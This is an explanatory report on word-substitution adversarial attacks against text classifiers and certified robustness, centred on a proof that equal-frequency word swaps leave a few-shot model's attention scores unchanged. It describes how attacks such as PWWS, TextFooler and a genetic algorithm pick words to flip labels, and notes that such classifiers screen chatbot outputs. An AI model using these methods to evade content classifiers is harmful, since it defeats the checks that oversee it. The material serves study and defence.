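# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitution, and what frequency-preserving substitutions prove

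## What a word-substitution attack is, and what it means to certify against one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A film review might be labelled positive or negative, an email spam or not spam, and a news story world, sports, business or technology. Companies use classifiers to filter what people post and, more recently, to screen what chatbots write. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) mentions classifiers that catch a chatbot giving financial advice or revealing private data.

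A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text, within stated limits, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The change can be tiny. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), replacing "funny" with "laughable" in an enthusiastic film review changed the label from positive to negative. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" went from negative to positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

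A certificate is a proof that no attack within the stated limits can change the label a classifier gives to a particular text. In 2019, Jia and colleagues built classifiers that come with such proofs for swaps between similar words. That year, Bao, Wu and colleagues also used the phrase "certified robustness" in *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures*, where they proved a theorem about swaps between equally common words. Their theorem concerns the weights a model gives to words rather than the final label.

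### Definitions

Write a text as x = x₁x₂…x_L, where L is the number of words, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to it. Let y be the correct label. For each position i, the set S(x,i) contains the words that an attacker may put there. It always contains the original word xᵢ, so the attacker may also leave a word alone. The perturbation set B(x) contains every text that one can build by choosing one allowed word at each position:

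B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i }

An attack on a correctly classified text succeeds if it finds some x̃ in B(x) with f(x̃) ≠ y. A certificate proves that f(x̃) = y for every x̃ in B(x).

Jia and colleagues defined the set this way because a proof about all allowed texts must specify which texts are allowed. They started from an attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which swaps words one after another and takes each new list of candidates from the text as it then stands. A swap at one position can therefore add or remove options at another, and the same word can be replaced several times. Jia and colleagues tied every list to the original text and ruled out repeated swaps at the same position.

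An embedding is the vector of numbers, often a few hundred long, that a model uses to represent a word. Words with similar uses tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Attackers also use embeddings to find near-synonyms, but usually not the same embeddings the classifier uses.

An attention score is the weight a model gives a word when it combines the words of a text into one representation. In Bao and colleagues' model, the scores α₁, …, α_L are positive and add up to 1, and the text's representation is the weighted sum α₁e(x₁) + … + α_L e(x_L), where e(w) is the embedding of the word w.

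The unigram probability P(w) of a word w is its share of all word occurrences in a corpus. A word that occurs 1,500 times in a corpus of a million words has P(w) = 0.0015, regardless of its meaning or the words next to it.

A bijection is a mapping of the vocabulary to itself in which every word is the image of exactly one word, so the mapping can be reversed. For example, a mapping that sends "film" to "table", "table" to "green" and "green" to "film", and leaves all other words unchanged, is a bijection. A mapping that sends both "good" and "fine" to "nice" is not, because a reader who sees "nice" in the new text can't tell which word was there originally.

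A frequency-preserving substitution is a mapping σ from words to words such that P(w) = P(σ(w)) for every word w. It is more restricted than an ordinary attack in one respect, because it treats every occurrence of a word alike, while an attacker may replace "film" in the first line of a review and leave it in the fifth.

### How attacks find the right words

In most of this research, the attacker has "black-box" access, meaning they can submit texts and read the output but cannot look inside the model. Some attackers see the classifier's confidence in each label. Others see only the label, which *SSPAttack* describes as a harder and more realistic setting. The best-known attacks use the confidence scores.

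The attack of Ren and colleagues, known as PWWS, takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. (For names of people and places it uses other names of the same type.) It runs in three steps:

- For each word, try every candidate and keep the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Call that reduction ΔPᵢ.
- Replace the original word with an "unknown" marker and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. This fall is the word's saliency.
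- Rescale the saliencies so that they add up to 1, multiply each by ΔPᵢ, and make the swaps in descending order of the product until the label changes.

On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional neural network from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Substituting synonyms picked at random replaced 22% of the words and left accuracy at 45.4%. PWWS reduced accuracy less on a four-topic news collection, where a similar network fell from 90.6% to 56.7%.

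*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that is greedy in the same way. It ranks words by deleting each in turn and measuring the effect on the output, and it skips function words such as "the". For each remaining word, starting with the most influential, it collects up to 50 neighbours in an embedding space built to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. It discards neighbours that have the wrong part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic similarity measure. If any of the remaining candidates change the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise it picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence and goes on to the next word.

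TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model that was then the strongest of the targets, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. Most of that drop came from using the ranking to choose which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues chose the positions at random but replaced the same share of words, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts at once. Its basic move is to pick a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, and look up its eight nearest neighbours. It keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The first generation consists of sixty texts, each made by applying this move once to the original. If none flips the label, the algorithm keeps the best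 one and fills the rest of the next generation with new texts. To make each new text, it draws two parents, favouring those closest to flipping the label, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic move to the result. Within 20 generations, this flipped the label of 97% of the IMDB reviews that the classifier had got right, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic move greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%.

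Most later attacks need fewer queries to the classifier. The attack in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) uses a dictionary of damaging swaps prepared in advance. It needs about 27 queries per text to reach a 99.7% success rate against sentiment classifiers of the same general family as BERT. One swap is often enough. Xu and colleagues ran three existing attacks on a BERT classifier and found that between 17% and 67% of the successful results, depending on the attack and the dataset, changed only one word.

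### Why the swaps need limits

The attacker's substitutions have to be limited, because a classifier that changes its label when "terrible" becomes "wonderful" is working properly. The limits have to keep the original label true of the new text, and some do this much better than others. The sentences below are invented, and the last row assumes that each new word is exactly as common in some reference corpus as the word it replaces.

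| Limit on the swaps | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Original | The acting was dull and the ending was a disappointment. |
| None (random words) | The the was of and the a was a in. |
| Synonyms | The acting was tedious and the finale was a letdown. |
| Unrelated words of equal frequency | The valley was loud and the ticket was a lieutenant. |

The random swaps turned "dull" and "disappointment" into "of" and "in". Bao and colleagues exclude arbitrary swaps because they can replace important words with words like "a" or "the". The random version no longer expresses a negative opinion, so it has no correct label for the classifier to get wrong. The synonym version is still a negative review. The equal-frequency version keeps only the pattern of common and rare words. It is hardly more readable than the random one, and "negative" is no longer the right label for it in any ordinary sense.

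Enhos and colleagues' definition of an attack requires that a human reader give the new text the same label as the old one. This is hard for a program to check, so attackers use word lists and similarity scores instead.

### Do readers accept the synonyms?

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest human study of the question, surveyed 378 people about the output of nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers, mixed with unaltered reviews. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the attacked texts and 88.8% of the originals. They therefore disagreed with the official label on about one in nine unaltered reviews, and the attacks lowered agreement by about another 17 points.

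Readers' accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. They were right 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance, for BAE and CLARE, which take their candidates from a language model's predictions of which words would fit. Accuracy was 74.8% for PWWS, 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of the genetic attack. The last two figures don't differ significantly from the one for unaltered reviews.

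Keeping the meaning is harder than keeping the label, and the attacks did worse at it. Participants gave the attacked texts an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 (the meaning is lost) to 4 (the meaning is kept), and even the genetic attack scored only 2.67. They also suspected a computer of having altered 60% of the attacked texts, against 21% of the originals. The label figures matter more for a certificate about labels, and the better synonym limits do fairly well on those, at least for English reviews of up to 50 words.

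Earlier studies also found that these substitutions often change the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. This held for every attack tested. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of the changes from two leading attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits on substitutions to match human judgments of meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

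The papers that introduced the attacks had reported better results. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers gave answers that matched the original label 92.3% of the time. Jin and colleagues used two judges per task, who scored the altered film reviews' similarity to the originals at 0.91 out of 1. Both panels were small and each judged only one attack, so the later studies seem to deserve more weight.

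One problem is that a word can have several senses. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example "I highly recommend it", where "commend" could replace "recommend" but "urge", a synonym in another sense, could not. They examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news texts and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. Their test is strict, and a wrong-sense swap probably preserves the label more often than the meaning. But automatic filters do little to help. On the sentence-similarity measure that many attacks use, antonym swaps scored about as well as synonym swaps.

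These faults also affect the certificate. If S(x,i) contains a word that changes the meaning, the classifier must keep the same label to be certified, even though that label may no longer be right. The certificate also does not cover attacks that use a genuine synonym missing from S(x,i).

### Why testing is not proof

Even if the lists are good, the failure of strong attacks does not establish robustness, because the perturbation set is too large to search exhaustively. Its size is the product of the sizes of the lists S(x,1), …, S(x,L), so 33 words with eight alternatives each give 9³³, or about 3 × 10³¹, different texts. Jia and colleagues calculated a median of 10³¹ allowed variants for an IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. At a million variants a second, checking them all for the median review would take about 10¹⁷ years. A genetic attack checks only thousands of variants, so when it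 fails, either there is no damaging variant or the search missed it.

The quantity one would like to know is robust accuracy: the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly in every variant in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute it directly for sets of this size, but two measurable numbers enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the accuracy on the texts that one attack found. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find damaging variants that this one missed. Certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate, is a lower bound because the classifier may be robust on texts where the method cannot prove it.

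True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a smaller gap between them gives a more precise estimate. Jia and colleagues trained one network to make its outputs easy to bound, and on IMDB it had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under the genetic attack. Its true robust accuracy on those test reviews is therefore known to within one percentage point. They trained another network of the same design in the ordinary way but added randomly altered reviews to the training data. It scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. It could be robust on anywhere from almost none of the reviews to about a third, so the attack result alone doesn't show that the extra data made it moderately robust. Both bounds also depend on the chosen perturbation set, so a certified accuracy for one set of word lists doesn't guarantee robustness for another.

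### An unchanged score and an unchanged label

An internal quantity g of a model, such as its attention scores, is invariant under a transformation if g(x̃) = g(x) exactly. The model's label is robust if f(x̃) = y for every x̃ in the perturbation set. Neither property implies the other. A certified classifier's internal values may change with every substitution, as long as they never change enough to alter the label. A model may also give the third word of a sentence a weight of 0.6 whether that word is "dull" or "loud" and still assign different labels, because the weight multiplies a different embedding in each case. Bao and colleagues prove that attention scores stay the same under a frequency-preserving bijection, but they point out that classification performance can still change because the embeddings generally change.

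## The theorem: equal-frequency swaps leave attention scores unchanged

Bao and colleagues proved their theorem about a model for few-shot classification, which means learning new classes from a handful of labelled examples. For example, a company that sorts customer messages by product might want to add a category for a new product on launch day, when it has only one or two messages about it. An ordinary classifier trained on so few examples would do badly.

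The usual remedy is meta-learning, which trains a model on many small classification tasks, called episodes, so that it becomes good at learning from few examples. To build an episode, Bao and colleagues pick N classes at random and draw K labelled texts from each. The model learns the classes from these texts (the support set), then classifies other texts from the same classes (the query set). Training adjusts the model based on its errors on the query set. Test episodes have the same form but use classes absent from training. In the hardest setting that Bao and colleagues report, "5-way 1-shot", the model sees one example of each of five classes, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

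Bao and colleagues added a third collection to each episode, the source pool. In training it contains every text from the training classes that the episode doesn't use, and in testing it contains all the training texts. The pool is used to estimate how common a word is in general, which is hard to do from five short texts.

### Why the model uses word statistics

Meta-learning already worked well for images. Bao and colleagues cite a system that recognised characters with 99.6% accuracy after seeing one example of each. Images of different things share low-level patterns such as edges, so a model can reuse what it has learned. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Learning to learn with distributional signatures for text data* (2019), a plain-language account of the work, describes a model that learns the digits 0 to 9 and then adapts easily to the alphabet. Text is harder because the words that separate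 sports news from politics barely help separate technology from medical research.

In the datasets, little carries over from the training categories to the test categories. In a collection of posts from 20 internet newsgroups, the words most closely tied to the hockey group include "hockey", "team" and "nhl", while those for the cryptography group include "key", "clipper" and "encryption". In Amazon reviews, 61% of the distinct words in the test categories never occur in the training categories. Bao and colleagues also give an example from a prototypical network, a standard meta-learner that assigns a text to the class whose average example is nearest. Given a headline from a HuffPost section for middle-aged readers, a class not used in training, the network put weight on "date" and little on "grandma".

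They computed attention from statistics about the words, which they call distributional signatures, instead of from the words themselves. "Nhl" and "encryption" are unrelated, but each is fairly rare overall and occurs mostly in one class. A rule that gives more attention to such words can work for classes the model was not trained on.

### From word statistics to attention scores

The model's attention generator applies such a rule. It takes a text x₁x₂…x_L and returns one attention score for each word, in four steps.

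The generator first measures how important a word is likely to be in general:

s(w) = ε / (ε + P(w)), with ε = 0.001

Here P(w) is the word's unigram probability in the source pool. The formula gives values near 1 for rare words, near 0 for very common ones, and exactly one half for a word that accounts for one in every thousand words. It reflects an old finding in text search that frequent words tend to be uninformative.

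Next comes a measure of how much the word helps to tell this episode's classes apart:

t(w) = 1 / H(P(y|w))

P(y|w) is the probability of the label y given the word w, estimated from the support set. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N) for probabilities p₁, …, p_N. If all five classes are equally likely given w, H is ln 5, or about 1.609, so t is about 0.62. As the probability of one class approaches 1, H falls towards zero and t grows without limit. The proof below estimates P(y|w) by counting, but the model that Bao and colleagues trained uses a small linear classifier over word embeddings instead.

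In the third step, the generator passes the pairs (s(x₁), t(x₁)), …, (s(x_L), t(x_L)) through a biLSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions, so its output hᵢ at each position can depend on the whole text. The biLSTM receives only these two numbers for each word, so it cannot distinguish words that have the same s and the same t.

Finally, the generator multiplies each hᵢ by a learned vector v and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1:

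αᵢ = exp(vᵀhᵢ) / (exp(vᵀh₁) + … + exp(vᵀh_L))

Bao and colleagues trained a network to combine s and t, rather than using a simpler fixed formula, because the two statistics carry different information and both are rough guides to importance. This is especially true of t, which may rest on only five texts. The network learns across all the training episodes. A linear classifier, fitted afresh in each episode, then predicts labels from the weighted embeddings.

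The scores depend on the episode as well as on the text, because t depends on which classes are present. One test text is a Reuters report that Finland's central statistical office had put unemployment at 6.7%. The generator gave the word "statistical" little weight when the other four classes were also economic, such as retail and industrial production, and more weight when they were cocoa, aluminium, copper and reserves.

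### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns a frequency-preserving substitution σ, which maps each word to one with the same frequency in the source pool. σ applies to every word in the support and query sets but leaves the source pool unchanged. Bao and colleagues chose this kind of swap so that words important for one class would become similarly important words, perhaps for another class.

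**Theorem 1.** Let σ be a mapping from the vocabulary to itself with P(w) = P(σ(w)) for every word w. If σ is a bijection, then for every text x in the support set or the query set, and its altered version x̃,

AttGen(x | support set, source pool) = AttGen(x̃ | altered support set, source pool)

AttGen stands for the full list of attention scores, so the equality holds position by position.

The theorem covers every such σ at once. A group of n equally frequent words can be rearranged in n! ways (24 for four words), and the total number of substitutions is the product over all the groups. This can be far too many to test one by one, as with the synonym variants of a film review. Testing is unnecessary because the proof shows that no permitted substitution changes any number that enters the biLSTM.

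### The proof

Take any word w in the original texts. In the altered texts, σ(w) stands wherever w stood.

**General importance.** The source pool has not changed, and σ preserves frequencies in it, so P(σ(w)) = P(w). Therefore

s(σ(w)) = ε / (ε + P(σ(w))) = ε / (ε + P(w)) = s(w)

**Class-specific importance.** Let c_y(w) be the number of times w occurs in support texts with the label y, and let c̃_y(w) be the same count in the altered support set. Every occurrence of w has become σ(w), and the labels have not changed, so σ(w) occurs at least c_y(w) times under the label y. It can't occur more often than that, because σ is a bijection and no other word turns into σ(w). Hence

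c̃_y(σ(w)) = c_y(w) for every label y

The estimate of P(y|w) from counts is the share of the word's occurrences that fall under each label:

P(y|w) = c_y(w) / (sum of c_y′(w) over all labels y′)

Every count in this fraction is the same for σ(w) in the altered support set as for w in the original one. The probabilities are therefore the same, and so are their entropy and its inverse, t.

**The biLSTM and the softmax.** At each position i, the biLSTM receives the pair (s(xᵢ), t(xᵢ)) for the original text and (s(σ(xᵢ)), t(σ(xᵢ))) for the altered text. The two previous steps show that these pairs are equal. The biLSTM's weights are also the same, so it produces the same outputs h₁, …, h_L for both texts. The vector v hasn't changed either, so the softmax returns the same scores α₁, …, α_L. This completes the proof.

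The equal-frequency assumption keeps s fixed, and the bijection assumption keeps t fixed. The argument doesn't depend on what the biLSTM has learned, so the theorem holds for a generator with random weights as well as for a well-trained one. It guarantees that the scores stay the same, but not that the original scores were sensible.

### A worked example

In an example episode, there are two classes, sport and politics, with one support text each. The word "goal" occurs twice in the sport text and "vote" occurs twice in the politics text. Neither occurs in the other text. The substitution σ swaps "goal" with "match" and "vote" with "tax", and leaves all other words unchanged. All four words have P(w) = 0.0001 in the source pool, and "match" and "tax" do not occur in the original support texts.

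Plain counting causes a difficulty here. "Goal" occurs only under sport, so its estimated probabilities are 1 and 0, its entropy is zero and t is infinite. Add-one smoothing, a common remedy, adds 1 to every count before dividing. The probabilities for "goal" become (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 for sport and (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.25 for politics. The entropy is then

H = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562

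and t = 1/0.562 = 1.778. Smoothing does no harm to the proof, since it adds the same constant to every count before and after the swap.

| Support set | Word | P(w) | s(w) | Count in sport text | Count in politics text | t(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | goal | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 2 | 0 | 1.778 |
| Original | vote | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0 | 2 | 1.778 |
| Altered | match | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 2 | 0 | 1.778 |
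| Altered | tax | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0 | 2 | 1.778 |

The swap σ turns the query text "late goal wins cup" into "late match wins cup". The biLSTM receives (0.909, 1.778) at the second position in both cases. If "late", "wins" and "cup" are missing from the support texts, their counts are zero and smoothing gives each class a probability of one half, so their t is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, before and after the swap. The inputs at all four positions are unchanged, so all four attention scores stay the same.

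The example also shows that the generator cannot distinguish "goal" from "vote", although they point to opposite classes. Entropy measures how strongly a word favours some class, but not which class, so the classifier has to get that information from the embeddings.

Swapping "goal" and "the" would break the equality. If "the" has P(w) = 0.05, its general importance is 0.001/0.051, or 0.020. The mapping is still a bijection, so the class counts carry over and t stays at 1.778. But general importance drops from 0.909 to 0.020 wherever "the" replaces "goal", and rises by the same amount wherever "goal" replaces "the", so the attention scores will generally change.

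Bao and colleagues also interpret the result as a statement about a change of task. Applying σ to all the texts in an episode creates a new classification problem in which "match" takes the place of "goal". If "goal" was a good clue to the class before, "match" should be an equally good clue now, and the generator gives it the same weight. They argue that attention ought to behave this way because a word's importance should depend only on the differences between the classes. On this reading, the theorem helps explain why the method transfers to new classes, and it seems more valuable for that than as a defence against attackers.

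### Other statistics that would work

Bao and colleagues remark that the theorem also holds if s and t are replaced by other statistics computed from unigram counts, meaning counts of single words. A permitted σ preserves the word's frequency in the source pool and its count under each label in the support set, so it also preserves any quantity computed from those numbers, provided that the formula is the same for all words. One could replace s(w) with −ln P(w), or t(w) with the word's largest class share, without otherwise changing the proof.

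The remark does not cover inverse document frequency, part of the tf-idf weighting that Bao and colleagues mention as a widely used distributional signature. It depends on how many documents contain a word, and two words can have equal overall frequencies but very different document counts. Suppose "goal" occurs 100 times across 20 documents of the source pool and "match" occurs 100 times across 80. Swapping them preserves P(w) but changes the inverse document frequency, so a generator that used it could return different scores. To restore the guarantee, σ would also have to preserve document counts. Word embeddings are a more serious exception, since two equally common words almost never have the same embedding.

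### Accuracy in 2019

The model's main purpose was accurate few-shot classification. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's account describes the model's main contribution as a new approach to meta-learning and doesn't mention the theorem. Bao and colleagues tested the model on six English datasets: newsgroup posts, two collections of Reuters news, Amazon reviews, HuffPost headlines, and sentences in which the task is to name the relation between two people, places or things. They averaged results over 1,000 test episodes and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

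In the 5-way 1-shot setting, the model's accuracy averaged 60.1% over the six datasets, ranging from 43.0% on the headlines to 81.8% on the smaller Reuters collection. With five examples per class, it averaged 78.0%. The best alternative on average, which used the same final classifier but weighted words by inverse document frequency, reached 52.6% with one example and 74.1% with five. A prototypical network built on a convolutional network reached 40.1% with one example. The attention scores also helped other classifiers, raising the accuracy of prototypical networks from 41.8% at best to 51.7%.

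Bao and colleagues then changed the generator in several ways to see which parts mattered:

| Attention generator | Average 5-way 1-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full version | 60.1% |
| Each word scored separately, without the biLSTM | 58.3% |
| Without t | 58.1% |
| With word embeddings as an extra input | 54.8% |
| Without s | 54.2% |

The result for embeddings is the most relevant to the theorem. Giving the model this extra information about the words lowered its score by 5.3 points on average. The drop was between 5.5 and 12.4 points on the four datasets for which Bao and colleagues had deliberately chosen test classes unlike the training classes. It was only 2.4 points on the headlines and 0.1 points on the smaller Reuters collection, where they had split the classes at random. This pattern fits their explanation that a generator with access to embeddings learns which words mattered in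 training, and that this knowledge is of little use for unfamiliar classes.

Restricting this model to word statistics therefore improved its accuracy on new classes and made the theorem possible. But all the accuracy figures come from unaltered texts, so they are not evidence that the model resists word substitutions.

### How later few-shot work treated the method

Later researchers have mostly used the method as a baseline. Han, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Adversarial Domain Adaptation Network for Few-Shot Text Classification*, criticised it for relying on word statistics and ignoring other information, such as how the words in a text relate to one another. Their model also weights words with a biLSTM, but feeds it word embeddings. To keep the model from depending too heavily on the classes in a given episode, they trained it against a second network, which is trained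 to distinguish the episode's query texts from texts of other classes. On four of the datasets, average 1-shot accuracy rose from 59.9% to 63.9%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that embeddings make the generator worse, but the second network probably explains much of the difference. When Han and colleagues replaced their adversarial component with an ordinary biLSTM, accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 68.4% to 61.9%, slightly below the older method's 62.6%. Embeddings may help only when something in the training discourages the model from memorising words.

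Han and colleagues illustrate their criticism with a headline about an Olympic committee chief who resigned over health issues. The older method gave more weight to "committee" and less to "Olympic" than theirs did, and it classified the headline as environment instead of sports. They suggest that it was transferring features from earlier training, since "committee" is useful for recognising politics. This is doubtful, because the older generator's biLSTM never receives the word "committee" and so can't have learned it in training. The weight must have come from the word's frequency and its estimated link to the classes in that episode. The example does show that these statistics can rank a word highly even when its meaning makes it a poor clue.

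Pre-trained language models made a larger difference. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) reproduced the published results of Bao and colleagues to within one percentage point and compared them with their own model, which treats classification as a multiple-choice question. It builds on a version of the language model T5 that had already had extra training in answering questions. Even without training on few-shot episodes, it did better than the older method on all five shared datasets. With that training, its 1-shot accuracy on the headlines was 78.6%, compared with 43.1% for the older method.

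More recent meta-learning models use BERT and the class names. *Improve Meta-learning for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines the class names with the text and uses the unlabelled query texts to improve its representation of each class. *Boosting Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Text Classification via Label-guided Distance Scaling* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the class name to correct for an unrepresentative example in the support set. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy in per cent on the four datasets that all of these papers share.

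| Model | HuffPost | Amazon | Reuters | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 43.0 | 62.6 | 81.8 | 52.1 |
| Han and colleagues | 45.0 | 68.4 | 82.3 | 59.6 |
| Bragg and colleagues | 78.6 | 84.3 | 96.9 | 70.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 57.0 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 77.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | 67.5 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 75.3 |

The method's accuracy is thus well out of date, but Gao and colleagues still tested with the same division of classes in 2026. The theorem does not apply to the newer models, because they all compute their representations from the words themselves. Swapping "goal" for "match" therefore changes their inputs at the first step.

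## What the proof assumes, and what fails without each assumption

The theorem makes five assumptions. Four are in its statement: σ is a bijection, it preserves frequencies exactly, it applies to both the support set and the query set, and the source pool does not change. The fifth appears only in the proof, where Bao and colleagues estimate P(y|w) by counting words. The counterexamples and calculations below are this report's, derived from their formulas for s and t.

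Most of them reuse the earlier episode about sport and politics, with add-one smoothing. In that episode, "goal" and "vote" both have s = 0.909 and t = 1.778, and a word in neither support text has t = 1.443.

### Merging two words

If σ sends both "goal" and "vote" to "goal", s stays at 0.909 because the two words are equally frequent. But the altered support set contains "goal" twice under sport and twice under politics. The smoothed probabilities are (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5 for each class, and the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693. The t of "goal", which was the most informative word in the episode, falls from 1.778 to 1.443, the same value as for a word that never appears in the support texts.

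Changing t changes the biLSTM's input but doesn't necessarily change its output, because a generator could learn to ignore t. The scores can change, though. For example, a generator that simply applies the softmax to the t values gives "goal" a score of 0.32 in the query text "late goal wins cup" and each of the other words 0.23. After the merger, all four words have t = 1.443 and a score of 0.25.

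The bijection condition is stronger than necessary. The proof uses it only to rule out that some other word also turns into σ(w) and adds to its count, and only a word in the support or query texts could do that. It is therefore enough that σ maps different words in those texts to different words. If neither set contains "zebra" or "violin", sending both to "violin" breaks the bijection without affecting any score. Any σ that meets this weaker condition agrees with some bijection on the words in use, because within each group of equally frequent words, there are as many unused words as words that no used word maps to, so one can pair them off.

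Even some mergers of words in use are harmless. For example, "late" and "wins" are both missing from the support texts. If they were equally frequent and were both replaced by a third missing word, their counts would be zero before and after the substitution, so t would not change.

Merging two words that favour the same class is less simple, because smoothing can change the probabilities even when the raw class shares stay the same. If "goal" and "match" each occurred twice in the sport text and nowhere else, the merged word would have a count of four, smoothed probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, and a t of 2.219 instead of 1.778.

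Synonym attacks merge words routinely, for example by replacing both "film" and "picture" with "movie".

### Changing only the test text

The theorem also requires the same σ in the support set and the query set. Suppose σ swaps "goal" with "match", as in the earlier example, but only the query text changes, becoming "late match wins cup". Since "match" occurs in no support text, t at the second position is 1.443 instead of 1.778. The query also loses "goal", the word it shared with the sport example.

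The usual attacks, such as PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm, edit the text that the classifier is about to label and leave the training data unchanged. The theorem does not cover these attacks, even when they substitute only equally frequent words, because it requires the labelled training examples to be rewritten as well.

The attacker would also have to replace every occurrence of a word with the same substitute. If they changed only one of the two occurrences of "goal" in the sport text to "match", each word would have a count of one. The smoothed probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3, and t would be 1.571 for both words.

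Swapping words only in the query often leaves the scores unchanged, at least when t is computed from counts, because a swap changes t only if the original word or its replacement occurs in the support set. In a 5-way 1-shot episode built from headlines, the support set is just five headlines, so most swaps replace one absent word with another, and both have t = 1/ln 5, or 0.621. An attacker would presumably look for swaps involving words that do occur in the support set.

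A query-only swap can also preserve the scores by coincidence. Because the generator cannot distinguish "goal" from "vote", "late vote wins cup" gets the same attention scores as "late goal wins cup", although the main clue to its topic now suggests politics.

One version of the model does keep its attention scores when an equal-frequency attack changes only the test text. Bao and colleagues tested a generator without t, which receives only s(w), a number that depends only on the word's frequency in the source pool. Replacing any word with one that is equally frequent in that pool leaves every score unchanged, whether or not the attacker also changes the support texts, merges two words, or treats all occurrences of a word alike. This version is invariant to many more substitutions than the model with t, but its accuracy is about two points lower.

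### Why the source pool has to stay fixed

The proof needs the frequency condition only because the source pool does not change. If σ also renamed the words in the pool, σ(w) would occur in the new pool exactly as often as w did in the old one, so s would stay the same for any bijection. For example, if σ swapped "goal" and "the", then "the" would be the rare word in the renamed pool, with P = 0.0001 and s = 0.909.

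A theorem about that case would need no frequency condition, but it would be close to trivial, because the output of a generator that receives only counts cannot change when words are renamed consistently in every text the counts come from. The theorem that Bao and colleagues proved is more useful because it compares altered texts with an unaltered reference. This fits how the model works, since the pool contains older texts on other subjects, which a new task or an attack on that task would not normally change.

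"Equally frequent" also means equally frequent in the fixed pool. At test time, P(w) is the word's share of the training texts, none of which belong to the test classes. Two words that are equally common in that pool may differ greatly in frequency in the texts the model classifies.

Many test words do not occur in the pool. They all have P(w) = 0 and s(w) = 1, so they tie exactly, and a permitted σ may rearrange them in any way. In the Amazon reviews, they are the 61% of the test vocabulary mentioned earlier, or 21,049 distinct words, and the number of possible rearrangements has about 82,000 digits. In the smaller Reuters collection, they are 2,481 of 5,249 words. Since these words are absent from the training categories, they probably include many that are specific to the new categories, which would make the theorem least restrictive for some of the words that matter most.

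### How many words have an exact partner

The condition is much stricter for words that occur in the pool. P(w) is the word's count divided by the length of the pool, so two words have equal probabilities only if they have equal counts. A word with a unique count therefore cannot be replaced.

Zipf's law gives a rough idea of how many words this affects. It is the observation that a word's frequency in a large text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Suppose the word of rank r in an idealised pool occurs 10,000/r times, rounded down. The pool then has 10,000 distinct words and 93,668 words in total.

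| Words | Distinct words | Share of running text | Equally frequent partners per word | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 most common | 100 | 55.3% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Others that occur more than 10 times | 809 | 23.1% | 0 to 75 | 0.49 to 0.89 |
| Occurring 2 to 10 times | 4,091 | 16.2% | 90 to 1,666 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Occurring once | 5,000 | 5.3% | 4,999 | 0.99 |

There are 118 words with a count that no other word shares, so σ cannot move them. They make up 57% of the running text and include the 100 most common words, which alone make up 55%. The first tie is between the words ranked 110 and 111, which both occur 90 times. The words that occur once are half the vocabulary and can be swapped freely with each other, but they make up only 5% of the text. Any permitted substitution would therefore leave more than half of the running words in such a pool unchanged, mostly words like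 "the", "was" and "and".

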